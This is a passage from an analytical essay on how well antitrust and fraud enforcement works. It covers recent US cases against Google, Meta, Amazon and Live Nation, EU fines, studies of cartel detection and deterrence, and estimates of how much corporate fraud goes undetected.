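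Google is also allowed to keep paying to be the default, as long as the deals are not exclusive. The states that sued alongside the department object that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Dreid 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google replies that it earned its dominance, and it wants the whole ruling overturned. The appeals court in Washington will hear arguments in both this case and the Meta case in January 2027 (Perlman 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

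### A market that changed before judgment

The case against Meta concerns its purchases of potential rivals. Meta, then called Facebook, bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, reviewed both purchases and did not block either. In December 2020, the FTC sued to undo them.

The FTC argued that Meta monopolized "personal social networking services", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family. By the 2025 trial, people mostly used Facebook and Instagram for other things. Meta told the appeals court that friends' posts make up less than 15% of Facebook's news feed and 5% of what users see on Instagram, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). Much of the rest is video that software selects from strangers' accounts, as on TikTok.

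The FTC had sued under a statute that lets it stop a firm that is breaking the law or about to. Judge James Boasberg therefore asked whether Meta had a monopoly at the time of trial, regardless of its position in 2012 or 2014. In November 2025 he ruled that it did not, because TikTok and YouTube belonged in the same market. The FTC has asked the appeals court to reinstate the case.

If the judge was right, competition corrected the problem before the law did, and breaking up Meta would have achieved little. But Meta kept both apps and whatever profits it made before TikTok arrived. A rule based only on present competition may suit a court that wants to repair a market, but it deters poorly, because a firm that buys its rivals can win in court if it delays judgment until a new competitor appears.

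### The cases still open in late 2026

The two Google cases and the Meta case left the agencies "0-3" in attempts to break up large technology companies (Koenig 2026, *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*). The next case is against Amazon, which the FTC sued in September 2023, claiming that it keeps prices high across online retail by punishing sellers who charge less elsewhere. One alleged method is to remove a seller's offer from the "Buy Box", the prominent purchase button, when Amazon finds a lower price on another site (Rhodes 2026, *Price Fixing*). In October 2026 a judge refused to postpone the trial from late March 2027 (Koenig 2026, *Amazon Can't Push Back FTC Antitrust Trial*). Both sides have since tried to narrow what it will cover.

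Apple may settle the US Justice Department's antitrust case before trial. It made several offers in 2026, and The Irish Times' *Apple in early settlement talks with US justice department over antitrust case* (2026) reported in July that talks were at an early stage.

The case against Live Nation, the concert promoter that owns Ticketmaster, has gone furthest towards a possible breakup. According to Houghton's *Live Nation Legal Tracker* (2026), the Justice Department and a group of states went to trial together in March 2026. A week into the trial, the department settled on terms that let Live Nation keep Ticketmaster, after contacts with the White House that the company disclosed only in October. The states continued the case, and in April a jury found that Live Nation had illegally monopolized ticketing for major concert venues and the market for large amphitheatres.

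The states want the court to separate Ticketmaster from Live Nation, and a trial on remedies could begin in February 2027. The judge must first rule on Live Nation's attempts to overturn the verdict. He is also reviewing whether the department's settlement serves the public interest. The settlement caps some fees, limits exclusive contracts to four years and makes the company give up 13 venues. The department defends it as faster than anything the states could win, according to Law360's *DOJ Defends Live Nation Deal As Boosting Competition Sooner*. That is probably true, since Live Nation plans an appeal that could last into 2028, but always accepting weaker settlements because courts are slow would give defendants a reason to delay.

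The verdict also carries damages, whereas the government's cases against Google did not seek damages for consumers generally. The jury put the average overcharge at $1.72 a ticket, which the law triples to $5.16. By Becker's reasoning, triple damages deter a firm only if it expects to pay them at least one time in three. Delay weakens the deterrent further, because courts rarely add interest for the years before a judgment.

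### Fines and advance rules in Europe

The European Union can fine a dominant firm directly, but proving a case there takes just as long. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for placing its own shopping service above competing ones in search results. The conduct began in 2008, the investigation opened in 2010, and Google lost its last appeal in September 2024. The Commission imposed two more fines in 2018 and 2019, bringing the total to €8.25 billion, though a court later annulled the smallest and trimmed the largest. By comparison, Google's parent company made about $34 billion in profit in 2019. In 2025 the Commission fined Google another €2.95 billion over advertising technology.

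The Digital Markets Act, whose main duties have applied since March 2024, is meant to avoid these long proofs. A company normally becomes a "gatekeeper" if one of its services has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU, and the company's revenue or market value is high enough. It must then obey a list of rules. The Commission does not have to define a market, prove a monopoly or show that the conduct harmed anyone.

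The list bans in advance much of the conduct that American plaintiffs are still trying to prove unlawful. A gatekeeper may not rank its own products above rivals', which was the issue in the shopping case. It may not stop sellers from offering lower prices elsewhere, which is close to what the FTC accuses Amazon of doing. The Commission issued its first fines under the Act in April 2025, 13 months after the duties took effect, fining Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million.

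Advance rules can forbid harmless conduct and miss tactics that legislators don't yet know about. Apple held back some software features from European users in 2024 and blamed the Act. Someone also has to check that companies follow the rules, because large companies don't always do so. Microsoft had promised the Commission that it would show European Windows users a choice of browsers, but for 14 months in 2011 and 2012 it failed to show the choice to about 15 million of them. The Commission fined it €561 million.

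Watson (2026), in *Reining in Big Tech Corporations*, argues for going beyond antitrust and regulating the structure of the large platforms. In her view, besides competing in markets, they set the terms on which other businesses can trade at all, much as a state does, and they lobby against rules that would limit them. She points out that states reined in the English East India Company and the monopolies of the late nineteenth century. Those precedents show that a state can restrain very large corporations, but Standard Oil's 39 years suggest that doing so may take decades.

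### Decree, distraction or new technology

Most of the older defendants eventually became less dominant. Supporters of antitrust law often credit the lawsuit or the decree, while sceptics credit new technology that they say would have arrived anyway.

The evidence that a decree weakened a monopoly is strongest for AT&T. Before the breakup, customers who wanted to use a rival long-distance carrier usually had to dial extra digits. The decree made the local companies give every carrier an equal connection, and AT&T's long-distance share then fell steadily. Later research also attributes more innovation by other firms to the decrees against AT&T. Technology and regulation mattered too. Microwave radio let newcomers build long-distance networks without laying cables across the country, and regulators had let the first of them into the market before the suit.

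Standard Oil's share of American refining had already fallen from about 90% around 1880 to about two thirds when the courts broke it up in 1911, as new companies grew up on the oil fields of Texas and electric light replaced kerosene, its main product. The successor companies had the same owners and at first mostly stayed in their own regions. But the breakup may have sped up the adoption of a new method of getting more petrol from crude oil. The old head office had refused to pay for it, and Standard Oil of Indiana adopted it soon after becoming independent.

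IBM never faced a decree in this case, so any effect must have come from the suit itself. The legal scholar Tim Wu argues that a firm under investigation behaves as if it had a policeman at its elbow. In June 1969, five months after the government sued, IBM announced that it would price software separately, which helped create an independent software industry. When it built its personal computer in 1981, it bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, and let both sell to other companies. But IBM also used outside parts because it was in a hurry. Its worst losses came a decade after the government dropped the case, and cheaper, smaller computers would have hurt a maker of large ones even without the suit.

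Bill Gates said in 2019 that the antitrust case against Microsoft had distracted him and that the company would otherwise have won the market for phone software. He is an interested witness, since this account makes Microsoft look better than the alternative, that Apple and Google made better phones. A small episode from 2007 is firmer evidence that the decree constrained Microsoft. Google complained that Windows Vista favoured Microsoft's own desktop search, and Microsoft agreed to change Vista under the enforcers' supervision. Nobody knows how many other ways of obstructing Google the company considered and dropped.

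These explanations can work together. New technology gives a rival an opportunity, and a court decree or fear of a lawsuit may stop the dominant firm from blocking it. Both judges in the Google cases remarked that artificial intelligence is changing the markets at issue, so if Google's share of search falls in the next few years, people will again dispute whether technology or the courts caused the decline.

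### What seven prosecutions cannot show

Two breakups in seven cases is 29%, but the sample is tiny. Even for a random sample of seven monopolists, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 4% to 71%. These seven cases weren't chosen at random, and a different list of famous cases would give a different result. The Supreme Court broke up American Tobacco two weeks after Standard Oil, but it cleared US Steel in 1920. The judges in the Alcoa case found a monopoly, but the company avoided a breakup, partly because the government sold its own wartime aluminium plants to new competitors.

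The government also chooses whom to sue. It may pick the worst offenders, the easiest targets or companies an administration dislikes, and we cannot tell which from the verdicts alone. A government loss in court is also ambiguous. "Tolerated" is the right label for Meta's position if the FTC was right about the purchases, but if Meta simply ran two good apps well, there was no offence to punish.

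Most of all, the seven cases reveal little about deterrence, which can only be measured by a comparison with firms that nobody sued.

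## Measured effects of antitrust enforcement

Statistics on cartels are much better than those on monopolists because authorities have prosecuted so many cartels. Levenstein and Suslow, in *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, count more than 500 that the US Justice Department took to court between 1961 and 2013. Economists have used such records to estimate how often authorities catch cartels and, with more guesswork, how many cartels enforcement prevents.

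### The yearly chance of being caught

Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, estimated that a cartel had at most a 13% to 17% chance of federal indictment in any given year. They inferred this from how long 184 cartels had lasted, all of which the authorities had caught between 1961 and 1988.

Suppose all cartels face the same risks, and the authorities find 100 that lasted one year, 83 that lasted two and 69 that lasted three. Each number is about 83% of the one before, so a cartel has an 83% chance of surviving each year and a 17% chance of ending. The average life is 1/0.17, or nearly six years. Undetected cartels don't distort this result, because the authorities find the same fraction of cartels of every age.

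However, a cartel can also end because its members cheat one another or the market changes. Harrington and Wei, in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration* *of All Cartels?*, point out that the method cannot separate these endings from convictions. If c is the yearly chance of collapse and q the yearly chance of discovery, a cartel survives the year with probability

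s = (1 − c)(1 − q),

and durations reveal only s. The figure of 13% to 17% is therefore a ceiling on the risk of conviction, which many later studies mistook for the risk itself.

We also can't work out from the durations what share of cartels is ever discovered. If active and newly collapsed cartels are equally easy to discover, that share is the yearly chance of discovery (q) divided by the yearly risk of ending (1 − s). With a 17.4% yearly risk of ending, a q of 8.7% and a q of 3.5% fit the data equally well, but the authorities eventually find half of all cartels in the first case and only a fifth in the second.

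Cartels differ in how stable they are and how easily they are detected, which biases samples of discovered cartels in two ways. Unstable cartels often collapse before anyone finds them, so discovered cartels look longer-lived than cartels in general. Easily detected cartels are over-represented and short-lived, which has the opposite effect. Harrington and Wei studied 224 American cartels that formed between 1960 and 1985 and lasted 5.8 years on average, and found that the two biases roughly cancelled out. They estimated that a cartel had a 17.4% chance of ending each year. They cite similar studies that found about 13% for 86 European cartels and 24% for more than 200 cartels in developing countries.

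Ormosi (2014), in *A Tip of the Iceberg*, used a method from ecology to estimate the share of colluding firms that are caught. If a biologist tags 100 fish and later finds tags on a fifth of a second catch, the lake probably holds about 500 fish. Ormosi applied this reasoning to firms that the European Commission caught between 1985 and 2009, some of them more than once, and concluded that it discovered less than a fifth of colluding firms. The method assumes that a first conviction doesn't change the chance of a second, so the estimate is too low if convicted firms stop colluding and too high if the Commission watches them more closely.

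Discovering cartels also depends on luck. *Detecting Cartels* (2005) describes how the chemical company Clariant bought a business from Hoechst, found evidence that the business belonged to a cartel, and reported this to the authorities. In the cartel for lysine, an animal feed additive, an employee of Archer Daniels Midland helped the FBI film the cartel's meetings in exchange for immunity.

### What a cartel can expect to earn

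The gain from a cartel depends mainly on the overcharge, the amount by which it raises the price. In its sentencing guidelines, the US Sentencing Commission has assumed an average overcharge of 10% since 1987. Connor and Lande, in *How High Do Cartels Raise Prices*, collected hundreds of published estimates and found a median of about 25%, with higher overcharges for international cartels than for domestic ones. The American Antitrust Institute (2013), which campaigns for strong enforcement, has asked the commission to reconsider the 10% figure.

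Critics doubt the estimates in Connor's collection more than his arithmetic. The estimates used different methods, some were made by experts paid by one side in a lawsuit, and cartels that raised prices sharply are more likely to be studied. A few very large overcharges also pull the average far above the median. Marcel Boyer and Rachidi Kotchoni corrected the same data for such problems in *How Much Do Cartels Overcharge?* (2015) and estimated an overcharge of about 16%.

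These figures can be put into the deterrence condition, which requires the penalty times the chance of paying it to at least equal the gain. For example, a cartel with sales of $100 million a year that lasts 5.8 years, the average in Harrington and Wei's sample, sells $580 million of goods. The American Antitrust Institute (2014) thinks authorities probably catch and convict no more than 25% of cartels. The institute advocates heavier penalties, so the last column uses a chance of 50%.

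| Overcharge | Gain | Penalty needed if 25% pay | Penalty needed if 50% pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the selling price (sentencing guidelines) | $58 million | $232 million | $116 million |
| 16% above the competitive price (Boyer and Kotchoni) | $80 million | $320 million | $160 million |
| 25% above the competitive price (Connor and Lande) | $116 million | $464 million | $232 million |

The guidelines double the 10% figure and start from a fine of 20% of the affected sales, here $116 million, which is enough to deter the cartel only in the most favourable case in the table. Judges adjust the fine for factors such as obstruction or cooperation, within a range of roughly 15% to 80% of sales. A fine at the top of that range, $464 million, would be just enough to deter the most profitable cartel in the table.

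A cartel's duration matters less than one might expect, because another year of collusion raises both the gain and the fine. It matters more once interest is included, since members earn the first year's profit long before they pay anything. The table also leaves out the sales a cartel loses by charging more, so it overstates the gains.

Customers of American cartels can also sue for three times the overcharge. If they always collected it, the most profitable cartel would pay $348 million on top of its base fine, for a total of $464 million, again exactly the amount needed. But customers usually settle for much less. Connor and Lande later studied 71 settled cases and found a median recovery of 37% of the overcharge. At that rate, the cartel would pay about $159 million in all, a third of the amount needed. Prison sentences for managers make up some of the difference, though nobody knows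 how much.

Some authorities set fines by dividing the illegal profit by the probability of detection, as Peru's antitrust commission does, according to *Probability of cartel detection* (2026). If such an authority mistakes the duration studies' 15% yearly risk that a cartel ends for the share of cartels ever caught, and the true share is 50%, it will set fines more than three times as high as the formula requires.

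### Leniency for the first to confess

Governments can raise the chance of conviction cheaply by giving cartel members a reason to inform on one another. In 1993 the Justice Department began guaranteeing immunity from prosecution to the first member to confess, if no investigation had started. A member that stays silent now risks a heavy penalty if another confesses first.

Nathan Miller, in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), studied twenty years of American cartel cases from before and after this change in leniency policy. Discoveries rose soon after the change and then fell below their earlier level, as we would expect if leniency first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. Using his model, Miller estimates that the policy raised the detection rate by 62% and lowered the rate of cartel formation by 59%.

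The pattern in the discoveries is stronger evidence than the two percentages. Nobody observed how many cartels formed, so the 59% depends on the model, and the later fall in discoveries could also mean that cartels had learned to hide better. Harrington and Wei applied their method to cartels formed between 1985 and 2004 and learned almost nothing about the yearly risk, because many long-lived cartels from those years had not yet been discovered.

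Leniency may also do more to expose failing cartels than to end profitable ones. Confessing means giving up future profits from the cartel, which discourages members of a profitable cartel but not members of one that has already collapsed. When a firm confesses after the collapse, leniency helps authorities punish past collusion but does not shorten it, although the prospect of a later confession may still deter firms from joining a cartel.

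The number of confessions is hard to interpret for the same reason. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, has reported that leniency applications around the world fell by more than half in the years after 2015. Fewer cartels may have formed, or confessing may have become less attractive, since a firm that confesses can still be sued privately and such lawsuits have become more common in Europe.

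### How much collusion the law prevents

To measure deterrence, a researcher needs to know how much firms would collude if collusion were legal. Several European countries once allowed cartels and kept registers of them, which offer a rough answer. Davies, Mariuzzo and Ormosi used evidence from legal cartels in *Quantifying the deterrent effect of anti-cartel enforcement*, and their best estimate is that enforcement deters two thirds of the harm cartels could do. On cautious assumptions it deters at least half, or seven times the harm that authorities detect. At that lower bound, authorities would detect about 7% of the potential harm and miss about 43%.

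This seems to conflict with the finding that a typical cartel can expect a profit even after fines, but both could be right. Some potential cartels would earn less than the average and find the risk too great, and a manager may fear prison even when the company would profit. The law also weakens cartels without punishing anyone, because courts refuse to enforce their agreements. Members can't sue a partner that cheats, as they could if the cartel were legal. So part of the two thirds may reflect how hard illegal cartels are to hold together.

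Registered cartels may also have been unusual in ways unrelated to the law, so the estimate could be far off. Block, Nold and Sidak provide more direct evidence in *The Deterrent Effect of Antitrust Enforcement*. They found that prosecutions for price-fixing reduced bakers' markups in the American bread industry. A single industry can't support a national estimate, but the result makes it hard to believe that prosecutions have no deterrent effect.

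Totals of fines are much weaker evidence. ITIF (2026), a think tank critical of European enforcement, puts fines on large technology companies at $2.03 billion in 2023, $6.7 billion in 2024 and $4.38 billion in 2025. A rising total could mean stricter enforcement or more offences, and we cannot tell whether breaking the law was still profitable without knowing how much the companies gained and how often offences were detected. Most of these were not cartel fines, but totals of cartel fines have the same problem.

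### Two remedies against Bell

Some of the best evidence on antitrust remedies comes from the Bell System, which comprised AT&T's telephone business and its equipment maker. In 1956, AT&T settled a suit that accused it of shutting rivals out of the market for telephone equipment. The settlement let AT&T keep its equipment maker but required it to license all its existing patents free of charge, including the early transistor patents.

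*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) measured how often later inventions built on Bell's patents. It matched each Bell patent with similar patents from other companies that the decree did not affect, so a general boom in electronics would have raised the count for both groups. The 2017 working paper version found that follow-on innovation rose by 17% and that young and small companies accounted for most of the increase.

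The lasting increase occurred only outside telecommunications. A small company could use a Bell patent to make a better hearing aid or computer, but it couldn't sell telephone equipment to Bell, a monopoly that bought from its own factory. The decree corrected only part of the harm because it didn't reduce Bell's power over its own market.

The 1984 breakup ended that control over the local companies' equipment purchases. Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer found in 2022 that the scale and variety of telecommunications innovation increased afterwards. This increase is harder to attribute to the court than the effects of the 1956 decree, because digital switching and cheap computer chips were transforming the industry at the same time, and a single breakup provides far less evidence than the thousands of matched patents in the study of the 1956 decree. Still, the contrast suggests that sharing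 a monopolist's technology does little for competition in the monopolist's own market unless customers are free to buy from someone else.

### Lawsuits and local economies

Most antitrust suits concern companies much smaller than AT&T. *Antitrust Enforcement Increases Economic Activity* (Babina, Barkai and colleagues, 2024) covers all 3,055 suits that the Justice Department brought between 1971 and 2018. Of these, 42% involved bid-rigging, in which supposed competitors agree in advance who will win a contract.

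The study compares the same industry in different states. If the department sued waste haulers in Louisiana, the study uses waste haulers in states without a suit to estimate what would have happened otherwise. This works only for local services, since a suit against a carmaker would affect every state. The study also excludes merger cases and keeps only the first suit against each industry in a state, which left 470 suits.

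After a suit, employment in the industry rose by 5.4% and the number of firms by 4.1%, compared with other states. The gains lasted for decades. In a smaller set of industries with better financial records, employment rose by 4.1% but sales rose by only 2.5%, and the sales increase could have been due to chance. If output grew as fast as employment, prices must have fallen by about 1.6%. This price estimate is the study's least certain result because the study has no direct data on prices.

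The employment figure is surprisingly large, because a typical suit concerns a narrower market than the industry category in the data. If the illegal conduct affected a quarter of an industry and the rest did not change, employment in that quarter would have to rise by more than 20% to produce the figure. The suit may have led other firms to compete more, through deterrence, or the department may have tended to sue where an industry was about to grow. Employment rose only slightly in the year before a suit, which is some evidence against the second explanation, and that rise could be a response to the investigation.

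Amorim Cabaço and Ravn (2025), in *Antitrust, Market Power, and U.S. Macroeconomic Outcomes*, find less favourable effects for similar cases. Using a record of more than 6,300 federal cases since the 1950s, they measure the intensity of enforcement by how far accused companies' share prices fell. More enforcement of every kind was associated with lower markups. But cases against cartels and other illegal conduct were associated with less research spending, lower output and higher unemployment, while merger cases were associated with higher national output.

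The local haulers and road builders in one study hardly resemble the large listed companies that Amorim Cabaço and Ravn study in the other, and large companies may respond to a suit by cutting costs. Babina and colleagues cite research by Cestone, Li and Volpin in which European cartel investigations led listed firms to lay off workers, though employment later recovered. The comparison between states is the stronger design because national trends such as a recession affect both groups, whereas a fall in national output after a burst of lawsuits could have many causes. Neither study settles whether suits against nationally dominant firms help, and Babina and colleagues explicitly leave those firms out.

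### Famous victories without lower prices

In *Does Antitrust Policy Improve Consumer Welfare?*, Crandall and Winston (2003) looked at several of the government's most famous antitrust victories and found little benefit to consumers. They also found little evidence of deterrence and advised the authorities to prosecute only the most egregious violations.

American Tobacco is their most persuasive example. In 1911 the courts divided its cigarette business among three companies, but this did not end market power in the industry. The three companies competed through advertising instead of price. Cigarette prices stayed roughly stable, and the companies earned about the same rate of profit from 1912 to 1949 as the trust had from 1898 to 1908.

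The evidence on Standard Oil is weaker. Crandall and Winston compared crude oil prices before and after the breakup, controlling for factors such as the number of cars. They estimated that prices were slightly higher afterwards, but the margin of error was more than twice the size of the estimate, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. Standard Oil was also a buyer of crude, so higher prices could mean that the breakup weakened its power over oil producers, which would count in the breakup's favour.

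On cartels, Crandall and Winston (2003) relied on five studies that found little or no fall in prices after prosecution. Connor (2004), in *Comment on Crandall and Winston (2003)*, objected that these were less than 2% of the literature on how much cartels raise prices. Comparing prices before and after an indictment can also mislead, because a cartel member facing a claim for damages has a reason to keep its price high until the case is over. A sudden drop would help customers prove the overcharge.

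Baker (2003), in *The Case for Antitrust Enforcement*, replied that the main benefit of enforcement is deterring anticompetitive conduct. He therefore compared periods with and without effective enforcement, and countries with different antitrust regimes, and concluded that the benefits far exceed the costs to the government and to firms. However, other differences between the periods or countries could account for some of the apparent benefit. Studies of the same episode also disagree. The United States suspended its antitrust laws for many industries in 1933, and a study that Crandall and Winston cite found that prices did not rise. Harold Cole and Lee Ohanian argued in 2004 that the legal cartels of those years did raise prices and prolonged the Depression.

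Baker is more convincing on cartels, particularly given the later work on leniency and local industries. Crandall and Winston's doubts have held up better on monopolies, where a court can break up a company and still leave customers with three sellers that don't compete on price.

### Firms after conviction

Companies usually survive antitrust convictions. Archer Daniels Midland paid a then-record $100 million in 1996 for its part in the lysine and citric acid cartels, and it is still one of the world's largest grain processors. The drug company Hoffmann-La Roche pleaded guilty in the citric acid case in 1997 and paid $14 million, while some of its managers were still running a far larger vitamin cartel, for which it paid $500 million two years later. Roche eventually sold its vitamin business but remained one of the largest drug companies.

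Researchers disagree about how often convicted firms offend again. Connor has counted hundreds of companies that took part in more than one international cartel, but many of those cartels overlapped, so a second case often concerns collusion that began before the first punishment. In *Recidivism Eliminated* (2011), three Justice Department officials counted only companies that joined a new cartel after an American conviction, and reported finding none since 1999. Their count better measures whether punishment changes behaviour, but it misses undetected new cartels. In Japan, Kei Kawai and Jun Nakabayashi documented construction firms that continued to rig bids for government contracts after being caught.

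A proper test of selection would require following a large sample of convicted firms and comparable innocent ones for decades, and no one appears to have done this. Share prices give a rough idea of how much a case costs a company. Amorim Cabaço and Ravn found that companies accused of collusion or other illegal conduct lost about 1% of their market value on average in the following months, and companies in merger cases lost about 2%. Investors may have expected some of the suits, so the true cost could be higher.

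A loss of that size does little to select against aggressive firms. In the invented industry where aggressive firms grow 8% a year and restrained ones 5%, an aggressive firm's extra growth makes up a one-off loss of 1% in about four months. Real cartel members may gain less than that from aggression, and a fine can ruin a small company. But for large companies, the law's measurable effects are to deter new cartels and restore competition after a suit, and the offenders mostly stay in business.

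## Corporate fraud: how much is detected and what it costs the offender

Companies accused of collusion lose about 1% of their market value, while those that American regulators have pursued for false accounts lost more than a third on average. Losses of that size seem large enough to drive offenders out of business, but they select against deceptive firms only if enough of them are caught. Nobody can directly count the frauds that stay hidden, but the collapse of an auditing firm in 2002 gave economists an unusual chance to estimate their number.

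### The Arthur Andersen experiment

Arthur Andersen was one of the five big accounting firms and audited about a fifth of large listed American companies. It also audited Enron, an energy trader that went bankrupt in December 2001 after years of false accounts. Prosecutors charged Andersen with obstructing justice because its staff had shredded Enron documents, and its clients left. Their new auditors had good reason to look for anything Andersen had missed. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) did too, because they were searching for other frauds like Enron's.

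In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) treat this burst of scrutiny as a natural experiment, comparing 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. They count only frauds that came to light by the end of 2003 and began before the end of November 2001, too early for the extra scrutiny to have deterred them.

Let f be the share of companies committing fraud, d the normal detection rate, and a the detection rate among former Andersen clients. Exposed frauds then make up f × d of the other companies and f × a of the former clients. Dividing one by the other gives

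(f × d) / (f × a) = d / a.

The unknown amount of fraud cancels out of the ratio. If the scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former clients, a is 1 and the ratio equals the normal detection rate. For example, if frauds came to light at 2% of the other companies and 6% of the former clients, the normal detection rate would be one third.

This method assumes that Andersen's clients committed fraud at the same rate as other companies. The evidence mostly supports this, despite Andersen's reputation. On eight measures of fraud for 1998–2000, its clients looked no worse than other companies. Andersen was convicted of obstruction, not bad auditing, and the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction. Dyck and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2004–2006, when the extra scrutiny of Andersen's former clients had faded, and found similar rates of exposed fraud in the two groups. If Andersen's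 clients had committed 20% more fraud than others, an estimated detection rate of 33% would rise to 40%.

The estimate assumes that scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients, which is surely too strong. If the new auditors and everyone else found only 80% of those frauds, a detection rate of 33% falls to 26%. The Enron scandal also made auditors more suspicious of companies that had never employed Andersen, so the comparison group probably had more of its frauds exposed than usual. Dyck and colleagues therefore call their estimate an upper bound.

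Counting every correction at a former Andersen client as hidden fraud, however, may make normal detection look worse than it was. An auditor who takes over from a disgraced rival can blame it for every doubtful figure, so some of the corrections may have concerned judgments that most auditors would have accepted.

### Four definitions of fraud

The results depend on what counts as fraud:

| Measure | Cases in the experiment | Detection rate | Large firms caught, in an average year | Large firms committing it, if a third are caught |
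|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed by an auditor | 21 | 29% | About 1% | 2.5% |
| Accounts corrected for more than clerical errors | 168 | 34% | 13.5% | 41% |
| Securities fraud alleged in a shareholder lawsuit | 63 | 47% | 3.4% | 10% |
| Accounting cases brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 59 | 52% | 2.6% | 8% |

The main detection rate of one third has a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. The rate pools only two of the four measures, auditor-exposed frauds and corrected accounts, because a new auditor is most likely to find these. Pooling all four gives 38%. The lowest figure, 29%, is based on only 21 frauds.

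The other headline estimate is that about 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with an interval of 7% to 14%. It is the 3.4% of companies caught in shareholder lawsuits divided by the detection rate of one third, which comes from different measures. Using the lawsuits' own detection rate of 47% would give about 7%.

Dyck and colleagues prefer the lower rate because some frauds leave no trace in the accounts, so even a zealous new auditor would miss them. Shareholders of the auction house Sotheby's, for instance, sued because it had not disclosed that its revenue depended on fixing prices with Christie's. The 47% is therefore probably too high, but nobody knows whether a third is the right figure for such frauds.

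These frauds are also only alleged. The lawsuits in the sample survived attempts to dismiss them and settled for at least $3 million, but no court decided whether anyone had meant to deceive. The 10% is an average for 1998–2005, which included the dot-com boom and the scandals after it. Congress tightened the rules on company accounts in 2002, and the study does not measure how much fraud the new rules prevented.

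Other methods give very different estimates. Dyck and colleagues cite a survey of 169 finance chiefs which found that 18% of companies manage their earnings to misrepresent performance. They also cite a statistical model in which 73% of chief executives manipulate their accounts and only 6% of the manipulation is detected. Minor manipulation is presumably more common and harder to detect, which would explain some of the difference.

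### Who exposes fraud

An earlier paper by the same three economists, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), examined who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17%, and journalists and industry regulators 13% each. Auditors exposed 10% and the SEC only 7%, although detecting false accounts is much closer to their job.

Employees have the best information, but they usually suffer for revealing it. Of the whistleblowing employees who gave their names, 82% said they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their responsibilities changed. Financial rewards seem to encourage reporting. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Congress created a similar reward for SEC informants in 2010.

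### What exposure costs

*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), by Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin, studied 585 companies that the SEC pursued for false accounts between 1978 and 2002. These companies lost 38% of their market value on average as the news came out. For every dollar by which the false accounts had inflated its value, a company lost that dollar and about $3.08 more. Fines and lawsuits accounted for only $0.36 of the extra loss. The other $2.71 was lost reputation, meaning that customers, lenders and investors would no longer deal with the company on the same terms.

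If we treat the inflated dollar as the gain from fraud, the expected loss at a detection rate of one third is $1.36 (a third of the $4.08 total), just enough to make the fraud unprofitable. At a detection rate of 24%, the bottom of the interval, the expected loss is $0.98 and the fraud roughly breaks even. Without the loss of reputation, the expected loss would be $0.45 even at the higher detection rate. Most of the deterrence therefore comes from customers and investors, though they usually need someone else to expose the fraud.

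The reputational loss is the least reliable estimate in this calculation, because it is what remains of the fall in share price after subtracting the other two losses. A share price also falls when investors learn that a business's prospects are worse than they thought. If Karpoff and his co-authors underestimated that correction, they counted some of it as lost reputation. The SEC also tends to pursue serious cases, so an ordinary exposed fraud probably costs less.

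Later research suggests that a firm's reputational loss depends heavily on whom it harmed. In a 2017 study of British financial firms, John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo found that reputational losses were nearly nine times as large as the fines when a firm had wronged its customers or investors, but negligible when it had harmed other people. This is consistent with the small losses in antitrust cases, since a cartel enriches its investors and its customers may have no other supplier.

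Karpoff, Lee and Martin warned in a 2017 paper with Allison Koester that widely used databases of misconduct often give a case a date months or years after the news broke. A researcher who relies on those dates will miss much of the fall in the share price.

Fraud can also be expensive for a company that nobody catches. Dyck and colleagues give the example of Olympus, a Japanese company that hid a $730 million loss for about twenty years, partly through bad acquisitions that cost it $300 million. They also cite a comparison in which shares in companies whose accounts looked manipulated returned 10.9 percentage points a year less than shares in other companies. That gap overstates the damage from the cover-up, because some of it must reflect overpriced shares coming back down.

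Managers appear to face severe penalties once the authorities name them. In a companion study, Karpoff, Lee and Martin followed 2,206 people whom American authorities held responsible for false accounts between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the proceedings, 93% had lost their jobs. 28% faced criminal charges, and prison sentences averaged 4.3 years. But the 93% partly reflects whom the authorities chose to name, because a manager whom the company has already fired is easy to blame. It also excludes managers who sold their shares and retired before anyone noticed the fraud.

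### Enron, Wirecard and JPMorgan

Enron collapsed before any court had ruled on its conduct. In October 2001 it reported a loss of $618 million and disclosed that the SEC was asking questions. Its trading partners and lenders then stopped extending credit, and it filed for bankruptcy less than seven weeks after reporting the loss. On the outcome scale, Enron was removed in 2001. Legal punishment came later and fell mainly on individuals. A jury convicted its former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, in 2006, and he received 24 years in prison, later reduced to 14.

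Wirecard, a German payments company, lasted longer because its regulator took its side. In January 2019 the Financial Times reported suspected forgery at Wirecard's Singapore office, with help from a lawyer who worked there. BaFin, the German financial regulator, suspected short sellers of manipulating the share price. It banned new bets against the shares for two months and filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists. Wirecard survived until June 2020, when its auditor, EY, refused to approve the accounts because nobody could find €1.9 billion that was supposed to be in Philippine banks. The company filed for insolvency within days, and the head of BaFin later lost his job. Whether Wirecard counts as tolerated or removed therefore depends on whether the case is assessed as of 2019 or 2020.

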